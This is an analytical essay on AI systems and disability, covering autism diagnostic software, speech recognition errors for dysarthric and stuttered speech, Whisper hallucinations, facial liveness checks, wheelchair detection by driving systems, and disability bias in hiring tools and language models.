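The clinical study found no significant difference in performance between boys and girls. This is only partly reassuring, because the software was scored against clinicians' diagnoses. *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) reviews evidence that diagnosis is biased by gender, race and class, and warns that classifiers will reproduce the bias. If the specialists and the software both miss an autistic girl, the test counts her as a correct negative. Using three specialists reduces individual mistakes, but not mistakes they all make.

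### Whose account counts

Keyes (2020) argues in *Automating autism* that accuracy is not the main problem with using AI to diagnose autism. Keyes read 82 papers on the subject, along with publicity for Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label training data. Many of the papers propose replacing conversations with measurements of eye movement, gait or voice, on the grounds that these are more objective. The designers of one app intended it for parents, carers and health professionals, but not for people who want to assess themselves. Another study collected data on autistic people up to the age of 17 and called their parents the "participants".

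Keyes concludes that this literature portrays autistic people as unable to know themselves, and asks whose view would prevail if one of them disputed an algorithm's result. Bennett and Keyes argue that automated diagnosis adds scientific authority to medical authority, gives the patient's own account even less weight and strengthens psychiatrists as gatekeepers. More diverse training data wouldn't fix this, because psychiatrists would still hold the power to diagnose.

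Wang and colleagues' list of harms specific to disability includes the complaint that automated systems lend authority to the medical model. The autism diagnostic tool Canvas Dx is a concrete case, and the complaint is convincing about the label's content. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (2026) describes how the tool's report maps a child's behaviour onto the DSM criteria, so every result comes with the manual's definition of autism.

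The claim about power is weaker. Clinicians without specialist training can use the device, which may loosen specialists' control over access without changing their definition. Keyes's evidence is also about how researchers write, so it can't establish how clinics treat a patient who disagrees. The patient's age matters too, because somebody has to speak for a two-year-old, but a 17-year-old can usually take part in the assessment, by speech or some other means.

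Keyes draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in Maitra, *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, 2010). One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity.

Suppose software classifies a 17-year-old as autistic and he says the result is wrong. If his psychiatrist dismisses the objection because autistic people supposedly lack insight into themselves, that is what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. It also traps him, because the label he disputes has become the reason for disbelieving him. If the psychiatrist listens properly and still finds the other evidence stronger, it isn't testimonial injustice, even if the psychiatrist is mistaken. The software's designers may have left no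 place for his account, though the software itself has no prejudice about him as a speaker.

Fricker's other form of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a community lacks the concepts to make sense of a marginalised person's experience. For decades doctors recognised autism only in children, so neither an autistic woman in 1960 nor the people around her would have known that autism explained her difficulties. A diagnosis can repair this injustice, so Fricker's work supports both wider access to diagnosis and Keyes's objection to how clinicians and researchers approach it.

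### A category that keeps moving

Labels also change the people who receive them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006). Experts classify a group of people, the classification changes how those people live and see themselves, and the experts' description no longer quite fits. Hacking didn't think doctors invented autism. Some people in 1950 would now count as "high-functioning" autistic adults, but nobody then understood themselves, or dealt with their family and employer, in those terms.

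In Hacking's account, doctors first diagnosed autism in children. Some of those children grew up and acquired fluent speech and social skills. Other, undiagnosed adults then seemed to have similar difficulties, and the category expanded. Some autistic people began to claim expertise on their own condition.

*The Age of Diagnosis* (2026), a London Review of Books review of a book by the doctor Suzanne O'Sullivan, reports that the recorded rate of autism rose from about 5 in 10,000 people in the 1980s to 1 in 100 or more, while the incidence of severe autism hardly changed. Looping explains only part of the rise, because reporting also improved and psychiatrists widened the criteria.

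A classifier's training labels can go out of date. A model trained on records from 1980 would have learned a much narrower definition of autism than clinicians use now. The toddlers Canvas Dx assesses don't know the word "autism", so the looping effect works indirectly, through parents, teachers and therapists, who may treat a child differently after a diagnosis.

Keyes worries about the opposite problem, that software could keep the category from changing. Suppose clinics everywhere adopted tools that analyse only images, and researchers then discovered that the sound of conversation was vital to understanding autism. Funders would have less reason to pursue the finding, and psychiatrists would find it harder to add to the DSM.

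This is a prediction, and the FDA's 2025 clearance partly addresses it by allowing Cognoa to retrain the model and add new features without further clearance. But the new features must come from the existing questionnaires and videos. Retraining also creates a risk that the model will learn partly from its own earlier results, if doctors relied on the device in making the new diagnoses.

### The case for a diagnosis

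The strongest argument for these tools is that, for a family awaiting a diagnosis, the alternative to software and a family doctor may be a long wait with no help. The latest NHS figures in *The Age of Diagnosis* include 227,813 patients with an open referral for suspected autism, and the reviewer describes diagnosis as a bottleneck on the way to support. The clinical study of Canvas Dx reported diagnoses more than two years earlier than the current average. Part of that gap exists because the device is only for children up to the age of six, but a family might still gain a year or more.

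Human assessment varies in quality too. As demand grows, less expert practitioners do more of the work, and the reviewer mentions a US study that found a 47% error rate in diagnosis. A tool that matches the judgement of three specialists could well do better than a hurried assessment, and it would be worth testing the two against each other.

Many people also want the label. O'Sullivan thinks doctors diagnose too readily, and she chose most of her interviewees because their diagnoses were problematic in some way. Almost all of them still considered the diagnosis a good thing, and the autistic people among them felt they understood themselves better. These are a few people selected by one doctor, but it would be odd to defend autistic people's authority over their own lives and then discount what they say about being diagnosed.

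Bennett and Keyes question whether an earlier diagnosis is better, because autism carries a stigma and because of the treatment that may follow. Keyes describes behavioural therapies that withhold food or touch from children to train them out of autistic behaviour. The FDA, announcing the original authorisation in 2021, called early diagnosis and treatment essential to a child's development. The disagreement is mostly about the treatment, since an early label can lead to speech therapy and a patient teacher or to punishment.

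The defence also depends on schools and health services requiring a diagnosis before they help. This rule makes diagnosis a bottleneck, but institutions could change it. Daivergent, which Keyes criticises, registers autistic workers without asking for medical documents. Health services may reasonably want more proof before paying for expensive care, but a school could offer speech therapy to any child who struggles to speak and let the family decide whether and when to seek a diagnosis.

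## Recognising speech, faces and moving bodies

Many systems that disabled people encounter are not designed to identify disability. A dictation program recognises words, a passport gate compares a face with a photograph, and a driving system detects people in the road. These systems can fail at three points, and the right fix depends on where the failure occurs.

Sometimes the sensor doesn't capture the signal. A camera fixed at standing height can miss a wheelchair user's face, and a person without fingers has no fingerprint to scan. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of speech in dementia, reports that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper returned no text when a person spoke too quietly.

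In other cases the signal is intact, but the model hasn't learned to interpret it. Someone with cerebral palsy may slur consonants in a consistent way that their family understands easily, while a model trained on other voices transcribes the words as nonsense. Training on more recordings of similar speech should reduce such errors.

Extra data won't help if the system's categories don't account for the person. Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues (2021), in *Areas of Strategic Visibility*, give the example of a Fitbit activity tracker that may not count wheelchair movement as exercise. An identity check that treats blinking as proof that a live person is present has the same flaw. If a customer's eyelids don't close, she can fail the check even though the software has correctly detected that she hasn't blinked.

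### How often speech recognisers get it wrong

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. A tester compares its transcript with a reference transcript, counts the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Some testers count wrong characters instead of wrong words, which usually gives a lower figure because a wrong word often has some of the right letters. Neither rate measures whether the transcript keeps the meaning. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, compare two transcripts of "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", a word error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which a voice assistant could have answered, but its word error rate was 40%.

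For stuttered speech, a model's score also depends on whether the reference transcript keeps the repetitions. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran eleven openly available models on 3,430 clips of interviews with people who stutter and scored each model against both kinds of transcript. NVIDIA's Canary model had the lowest word error rate against the sentence the speaker intended, at 13.9%, followed by Whisper at 16.1%. A different NVIDIA model had the lowest rate against a transcript with every repetition, at 17.2%, although it came fifth on intended speech.

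The winners differ because Canary and Whisper choose each word partly from the words they have already written, so they tend to smooth over a repeated syllable. The other model follows the sound at each moment more closely. Smoothing can also cause serious errors. Canary transcribed one speaker's "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". The test included no fluent speakers, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from stuttering.

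Adapting a model to stuttering does not have to make it worse for everyone else. In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), the model trained only on stuttered speech also made the fewest errors on fluent speech. Transcription may therefore avoid the trade-off that Apple's endpointer faced, where fewer interruptions for some people meant a longer wait for others.

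Dysarthria, slurred or effortful speech caused by a neurological condition, affects an estimated 170 in 100,000 people. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. Such services get fewer than 5% of words wrong on typical speech.

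| Severity of dysarthria | Word error rate, best service | Word error rate, worst service |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Results for severe dysarthria varied widely around the averages. Pooled across the services, about 10% of the transcripts were perfect and 28% had an error rate of 100%, so a user could not rely on any particular sentence being transcribed correctly. Only four speakers had severe dysarthria, and newer services may do better than these, which date from 2025.

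One hope was that general-purpose models would use context to work out unclear words, as a friend does. In this test, they did no better than ordinary speech recognisers on severely affected speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers gave two models clinical details of how each speaker's voice was affected. The models did hardly any better with correct details than with wrong ones.

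### What better data has changed

Until recently, the largest public collection of dysarthric English suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project set out to build a larger one by recording people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke, mostly at home on their own devices. Its first public challenge, in 2025, used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organisers tested the entries on speakers and sentences absent from the training data. Whisper, with no extra training, had a word error rate of 17.8%, and the best of the 22 teams reached 8.1%.

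All the leading teams fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they continued its training on new examples. The top five systems' average error rate fell more for people with ALS (from 16.9% to 7.4%) than for people with Parkinson's (from 17.1% to 10.1%), even though people with Parkinson's supplied about three-quarters of the speech.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) held its second challenge at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Only 13 of the 193 people in its hidden tests have Parkinson's. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one company's entry, a public NVIDIA model fine-tuned on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. On the first hidden test, it got 11.7% of words wrong, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. The paper predates the final ranking.

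They also sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech, then compared the NVIDIA model before and after fine-tuning. The figures below are character error rates on sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
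| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning removed 41% of the errors for the hardest speakers and 20% for the easiest. This is encouraging because training to reduce average error often favours the people a system already serves well. But the system still got nearly a third of characters wrong for the hardest group, about 16 times the error rate for the easiest. In 2026, good dictation is possible for many people with mild dysarthria, but people with severe dysarthria still can't rely on it. Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the remaining error rates are usable in practice.

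The next gains may come from training on recordings of the individual user. Google's Project Euphonia showed that fine-tuning a model on one person's speech can substantially reduce errors. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes the project's free toolkit, which includes a phone app for recording phrases and code for adapting an open model to the speaker. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Green and colleagues in which personalised models outperformed human listeners on short phrases.

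Personal recordings seem to help most with short phrases. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the character error rate was 0.75% when people repeated a sentence they had recorded for training, but 5% when the same people said something new. A personal model could work very well for someone who mostly needs the same thirty commands to run their home, while free conversation would remain harder. Alsayegh and Masood also consider recording too burdensome for many of the people who would benefit.

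Deaf people who speak are largely missing from this progress. Neither the Speech Accessibility Project's five conditions nor the recordings Alsayegh and Masood used include deafness, so their results provide little evidence about how well these systems transcribe deaf people's speech. A Deaf person who signs and doesn't speak could not use even a perfect speech recogniser for input.

### Sentences that nobody said

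Readers can tell that something went wrong when a transcript is garbled, but Whisper can also write fluent sentences that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection built around people with aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury.

About 1% of the Whisper transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. That is roughly 130 clips with invented text, about 50 of them harmful. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer silences, a symptom of aphasia.

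Silence probably matters because Whisper, like Canary, predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced. During a long pause the audio provides almost no evidence, so the model can fill the gap with whatever text seems likely. The same reliance on likely text smooths over stutters.

Developers have found partial fixes. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that invented no harmful text when transcribing the recordings Koenecke's group had identified. It got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings, but deleting any fragment shorter than 50 milliseconds removed the repeats.

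The standard versions of Whisper still have the underlying weakness. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues (2025) got text back from Whisper large-v3 for 40.3% of clips without any speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) describes the same behaviour and warns that other models trained on Whisper's transcripts may pick up its faults. The evidence for this is mixed, because *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained in this way, invents less text on long recordings than the original. These newer tests mostly use noise, music or silence, so they show that the weakness persists but don't measure how often Whisper now invents text when transcribing people with aphasia.

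*Calm-Whisper* also suggests that reviewers can usually recognise and remove invented text. That may be true where somebody checks the transcript against the recording, but a doctor who reads a summary a week later cannot know that the patient was silent at that point.

### Faces that the camera won't accept

A remote identity check usually has two stages. The first, liveness detection, checks that a live human face is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, mask or deepfake. If the face passes, the software compares it with a stored image. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, separates the two stages because a person can fail the first without the software attempting a match.

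In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor in India, went to a bank branch to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible, according to NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict*. India's Supreme Court ruled in her case on 30 April 2025 that such checks violated the rights to life, equality and dignity. Simte (2025) reports in *Access Denied?* that the court issued twenty directives, including an end to restrictive definitions of liveness, paper and offline alternatives, and human help. Ordering other ways to pass was sensible, because a better blink detector would not have helped her.

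The cause is often less clear. Autumn Gardiner, who has a rare condition affecting the muscles around the mouth, went to update her driving licence in Connecticut, and the software rejected one photo after another while people watched. Futurism's *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face* retells the story from a WIRED report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software had not been trained on faces like hers or applied a rule that her mouth did not meet.

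For *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed 60 people in 2024 with conditions such as scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and unusual bone structure. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never, and 27% said they always worked. Secure apps, such as banking apps, never worked for 14% of those who had tried them. Phone unlocking did better, usually working for 43% and always for 19%. One respondent had a job offer but couldn't complete the required background check because the identity apps did not accept their face as real.

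The group recruited respondents through its own networks, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. E-gates fail other travellers too, but the group didn't survey anyone without a facial difference for comparison. It acknowledges this gap and its small sample. One respondent, who has a birthmark, had a better experience and said that a photo app sorted their pictures more accurately than other people's, probably because the birthmark made them stand out.

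Vendors' own figures may not show how well face verification works for people with facial differences. Che reports that a face-verification product from iProov earned a certificate in 2024 with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory, but the certificate has no separate results for this group. An estimated 72 million people have a facial difference, less than 1% of the world's population, so a test panel could easily include none of them.

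Some alternatives exist. Apple lets iPhone owners switch off the requirement to look at the phone with open eyes, although this makes it easier for someone else to unlock the phone while the owner sleeps. The US government's Login.gov service offers in-person identity checks. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Failures in Face Recognition* (2025) that every such system needs an easy-to-use backup. Fingerprints are a common backup, but one survey respondent couldn't use them either, and Simte notes that years of manual work can wear them away.

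### Wheelchair users in the road

A driving system has to detect a person, track them from one camera image to the next and predict where they will go. Treviranus's account of the friend who pushes a wheelchair backwards doesn't show which step failed.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports how often several pedestrian detectors designed for driving missed people in different poses. The detectors missed significantly more people when any joint was hidden, including the ankles, knees and hips. They also missed more people who were seen from the side or stood with their legs together. The results concern people on foot, but they suggest that detectors may also miss wheelchair users more often, because a wheelchair's frame often hides part of the legs, the legs don't stride, and a parked car hides more of a seated person than a standing one.

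Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) provide data for testing this directly in *PMMA*. They filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers and sorted them into nine categories, five of them involving wheelchairs. One category is a wheelchair user alone, and others separate the person in the chair from the person pushing it. They then ran seven general detection models on the images to set a benchmark. Neither study tested a complete driving system, so neither can show how often a car would fail to stop.

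Finer categories should help with prediction, because a person pushing an empty wheelchair moves differently from someone sitting in it. But none of the nine categories covers the direction a wheelchair user travels. A model could correctly label Treviranus's friend as a wheelchair user and still predict that he was about to roll back to the pavement.

### The dilemma of visibility

Most of these repairs need more data about disabled people's voices, faces and movements. Mankoff and colleagues argue that such data can cause harm as well as prevent it. People whom a biometric system can't recognise may lose access to their money or work. But a system that can detect a disability can also track how it progresses, and might reveal it to others before the person has a diagnosis. Mankoff and colleagues cite research that detects Parkinson's disease from the way someone walks or moves a mouse,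 and they worry that insurers, medical services and employers could use such information against people.

The Speech Accessibility Project's recordings, collected to improve speech recognition, are also used in research on assessing impairment. Speech-language pathologists scored some of the recordings from 1 to 7 on features such as imprecise consonants and flat pitch. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) and *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026) both use these scores to develop models that grade how impaired a voice sounds. A therapist could use the grades to follow a patient's recovery, but an insurer could also run the same kind of model on recorded phone calls.

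*Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) covers both recognising aphasic speech and detecting aphasia from it. Its speech recogniser had a word error rate of 24.5% for people with aphasia, against 38.4% for Whisper. A classifier then used features of the speech to detect aphasia with 86.6% accuracy, identifying 79% of the people with aphasia and wrongly flagging about 5% of the others.

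Even a classifier this accurate would be dangerous outside a clinic. If a company screened 10,000 callers, 50 of whom had aphasia, the classifier would flag about 40 of the 50 and about 530 of the other 9,950. Roughly 93% of the people flagged would not have aphasia, and the company would have learned something private about the 40 who did.

Consent and on-device processing might allow people to be understood without being tracked. People would choose to contribute recordings for training, and the finished software would run on the user's own device, so nobody else would get the audio. The Speech Accessibility Project goes some way towards providing the consent. Its contributors are volunteers, research teams sign an agreement before they get the data, and the organisers of the 2025 challenge kept the test recordings on a private server.

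Transcribing speech on the user's own device looks increasingly practical. Nguyen and colleagues also entered versions of their model that transcribe live on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that large models usually need. The later versions delivered the final text about half a second after the speaker stopped, with a character error rate of around 8%, against 7.8% for their best offline entry. They didn't test phones, but a good laptop seems a realistic target. If the software writes the intended sentence, local transcription has the further advantage that the text leaving the device omits the repetitions and slurring that would reveal a disability.

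Keeping the audio on a person's phone solves only part of the problem, because an app could grade their voice there and send the company only the grade. Agreeing to transcription does not mean agreeing to a medical assessment, so users need control over what the software infers as well as over the recording.

Consent also requires a real chance to refuse, and Prasun could not get her account without the blink test. Alternatives like those the Indian court ordered would protect privacy as well as access, because people could refuse the camera without losing the service. Mankoff and colleagues make a related demand, that people should be able to override a biometric system when its result is wrong.

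Cars film pedestrians without asking for their consent. The best protection is probably to collect less, since a car needs to know where someone is and how they are moving, but not their name or diagnosis. It could discard most footage within seconds. However, developers learn most from rare cases, so they have the strongest reason to keep those clips, and the people in them may be easy to identify. Anyone who knows a man who pushes his wheelchair backwards, for example, would recognise him. Filming volunteers, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids keeping footage of people who never agreed to it.

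## Reading ability and character from behaviour in hiring

A speech recogniser has done its job when it writes down the right words. Hiring software often goes further and treats the way someone speaks, looks or clicks as evidence of what kind of worker they would be. Employers use it to rank CVs, score recorded video interviews and run short computer games that measure things like attention. The reasoning behind these uses has three premises:

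1. A trait, such as alertness or conscientiousness, predicts good work in the job.
2. A behaviour that software can measure reveals the trait.
3. The behaviour reveals the trait equally well in everyone who applies.

If all three premises hold, an employer who prefers high scorers will get better workers. An employer can check the first two by comparing its hires' scores with how well they later did. This comparison is much less useful for checking the premise about everyone, because rejected applicants have no later performance to compare. If a test wrongly rejects most disabled applicants, the employer's records will contain hardly any evidence of the mistake.

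Psychologists call the condition in the third premise measurement invariance. At every level of the trait, it requires that

average score of disabled applicants at that level = average score of non-disabled applicants at that level

Two people who are equally alert should expect the same score for alertness, whether or not one of them is disabled. This doesn't require disabled and non-disabled people to have the same average score overall.

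### Eye contact, reaction time and a gap in a CV

Eye contact in a video interview is a poor sign of confidence. An autistic applicant may look away to concentrate on the question, and a blind applicant may not know exactly where the camera is, but either could be as confident as someone who looks straight into it. Recalibrating the score wouldn't help much, because looking away means different things in different people, so it is more sensible to leave gaze out. For most jobs, the link between eye contact and good work is doubtful anyway.

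Reaction time is easier to repair. In a typical game, the applicant presses a key when a shape changes colour, and the software treats speed as a sign of alertness. The time it records has two parts:

recorded time = time to notice and decide + time to press the key

Suppose two applicants each take 0.30 seconds to notice and decide. One then presses the key in 0.15 seconds, while the other, who has cerebral palsy, takes 0.45 seconds. Their recorded times are 0.45 and 0.75 seconds, so a cut-off of 0.60 seconds rejects the second applicant for a difference that has nothing to do with alertness. The designers could measure each person's pressing speed separately and subtract it, but this wouldn't help a blind applicant whose screen reader can't read the game. If the job demands fast key presses, the total time is the right thing to measure.

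A gap in employment is a harder case because the record is accurate. Nadia, the hypothetical bookkeeper with undiagnosed joint pain, might spend eight months off work and then return on medication that controls it. Software that treats gaps as a sign of unreliability would mark her down for an illness that no longer affects her work.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are disabled. Forty of the disabled applicants have an employment gap, as do 90 of the other 900. Software that rejects everyone with a gap removes 40% of the disabled applicants and 10% of the rest, although it has no information about disability. Deleting the gap from the data may not be enough, because a model can calculate it from the dates of each job. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models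 inferred personal characteristics that a CV didn't state.

It's also possible that gaps predict something an employer cares about, such as how soon a new worker leaves. The software would then be accurate on average but still reject people for having been ill. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify the criterion, and under the law on screen-out, it also matters whether the job requires it.

### Emotion recognition

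Some software is meant to infer emotions from a person's face, voice or words. Using it in hiring adds another step, because the employer has to infer a feeling from a facial movement, then a trait such as enthusiasm from the feeling, and then good work from the trait.

The first of these steps is weak for people in general. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. The step is even weaker for some disabled people. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile, and Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, so software could score an eager applicant as bored.

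In *Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States* (2025), Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber surveyed about 600 American adults on how comfortable they would be with emotion recognition in eleven settings. They recruited extra participants from groups they considered more likely to suffer harm, including disabled people. Comfort was low even in health care, where it was highest. Disabled people and people of minoritised genders were significantly less comfortable than others in several settings.

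The survey measured attitudes, so it is evidence about who expects trouble but not about how often trouble occurs. How accurate people thought the technology was explained much of the variation in their comfort with it. Better accuracy would probably win some people over, but software that correctly detected depression in an applicant's voice would give the employer information that many applicants choose not to disclose.

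HireVue, a large American supplier of video interviews, announced in early 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis from its assessments. The European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. Software can still score what applicants say, which depends on transcribing their speech correctly.

### A Deaf employee's video interview

D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent, had worked for several years at Intuit, an American financial software company, when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. She had to take an automated HireVue interview and didn't get the job. In March 2025 the ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, and its partners filed a complaint on her behalf with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law.

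The complaint describes two separate failures, one in captioning and one in speech recognition. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that some spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles. D.K. had asked for captions written by a person and alleges she didn't get them. The ACLU argues that HireVue's software was unlikely to recognise and analyse a deaf speaker's words accurately. The ACLU also alleges, according to the trade publication HR Dive, that the software does worse with speakers who are not white.

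According to Proskauer's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool*, a law firm's summary, D.K. received automated feedback after the interview advising her, among other things, to "practice active listening". Someone who can't hear an uncaptioned question may give an answer that doesn't fit it. If her account is right, the system wrongly inferred a flaw in her character from the effects of a missing caption. Her years of positive feedback about communication at Intuit suggest that her colleagues would have disagreed with that assessment.

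Both companies rejected the complaint. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, the argument about inaccurate scoring is much weaker, although the feedback would then need another explanation. The argument about captions would hold either way, because a Deaf applicant needs to know the question whether a person or a program judges the answer.

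### CVs that differ by four lines

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial hiring system, but anyone can give a chatbot two CVs and ask which is better. Glazko and colleagues did this with GPT-4 when recruiters were sharing advice online about using it for this. They started with the real CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They then made an enhanced version with four extra items, each mentioning a disability: a finalist place for a leadership award, a scholarship, a talk on a student panel, and membership of a student organisation. Together these items made up less than 7% of the CV.

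The researchers gave GPT-4 a real advertisement for a student research job and asked it to rank the two CVs, ten times for each of six versions. The enhanced CV contained everything in the other one and more, so it should have come first every time. To check for random error, they also had GPT-4 compare two identical CVs, and it correctly called a tie in seven of ten trials. Extra awards that didn't mention disability did not lower a CV's ranking.

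| Disability mentioned in the enhanced CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by the customised version (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

GPT-4 preferred the stronger CV in only a quarter of the trials, less than the half expected by chance. Its written explanations suggest why. It treated disability awards as a distraction from research, and in one trial it described the candidate's research focus as narrow and centred on cerebral palsy, although the research on both CVs was the same. It mentioned a lack of leadership experience more often for the autistic candidate, even though that candidate had an additional leadership award. The word "commendable" appeared only in descriptions of the enhanced CVs, usually next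 to a criticism. These explanations are useful evidence of the model's associations, but they may not describe what actually produced the rankings.

The customised version was GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid ableist bias and apply principles of disability justice, which anyone could have set up without writing code. It ranked the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 trials, a large improvement from a few paragraphs of text, but the instructions made no difference for depression. The test also can't show whether the model was being fair or favouring disabled people, because the disabled candidate always had the better CV. A model that simply favoured disabled people would have scored 60 out of 60. A fuller test would include pairs in which the disabled candidate was equally or less qualified.

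The experiment used one CV, one job and ten trials per comparison. The improvement was statistically significant only for deafness and for disability in general. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 had this bias in 2024, but it isn't enough to reliably rank disabilities by how much each one disadvantages an applicant.

### Hiring conversations written by language models

To study what language models write about disabled job candidates, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, write dialogues between two hiring managers discussing a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. They combined three disabilities (blindness, cerebral palsy and autism) with different genders, nationalities and Indian castes to make 47 profiles, including one that mentioned no identity. Each model wrote five dialogues per profile and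 job, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

The researchers defined eight kinds of harm with the help of four disabled experts. They include infantilisation (doubting that the candidate can cope alone), tokenism (valuing the candidate mainly for diversity) and superhumanisation (crediting the candidate with extraordinary gifts). People labelled 165 dialogues, and GPT-5 labelled the rest after its labels agreed reasonably well with theirs.

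At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the dialogues about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the 60 dialogues about the candidate with no stated identity. In one dialogue, a manager wondered how a blind teacher would handle a classroom, and in another, a manager speculated that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code". Tokenism, superhumanisation and treating candidates as inspiring rose by a further 10% to 51% on average when the candidate was also a woman, transgender or from the Dalit caste, which has long suffered severe discrimination. Standard filters for toxic language flagged none of these harms.

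The figure of 99.7% needs careful reading for three reasons:

- The prompt put the candidate's identity in front of the model and gave little other information besides age and experience, so the dialogue was almost bound to discuss disability.
- Some of the definitions are broad. Offering assistive technology counts as a harm if the candidate hasn't asked for it, although a manager who raised the subject might simply be trying to help.
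- Several measures reached almost 100% for every disability, so they can't separate a clumsy remark from a reason to reject someone.

The study also scored the wording of the dialogues, not who got the job. It supports the conclusion that these models strongly associated disability with doubt, rescue and inspiration, which is worrying in a tool that summarises candidates for a recruiter. It can't show how many disabled people would miss out on a job as a result. Phutane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kameswaran and colleagues that also found disability bias when language models evaluated interviews.

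The models in both experiments are now well behind the best available ones. Newer models may have lost some of these biases. They may also have learned to avoid the telltale phrases while ranking people in the same way. Repeating the CV experiment would be more informative than counting harmful sentences again, because it measures how models rank people.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important legal test concerns Workday, a Californian company with software used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday, and all of them had rejected him. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

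Some of the applications required a personality test or other assessment. As Judge Rita Lin (2024) recounts in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests, and that Workday's software uses the results to recommend whom to reject. His allegation challenges the premise that a test reveals a trait equally well in everyone. In July 2024 Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, who cannot escape discrimination law by handing their hiring to someone else. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but Mobley can still argue that they have an unequal effect.

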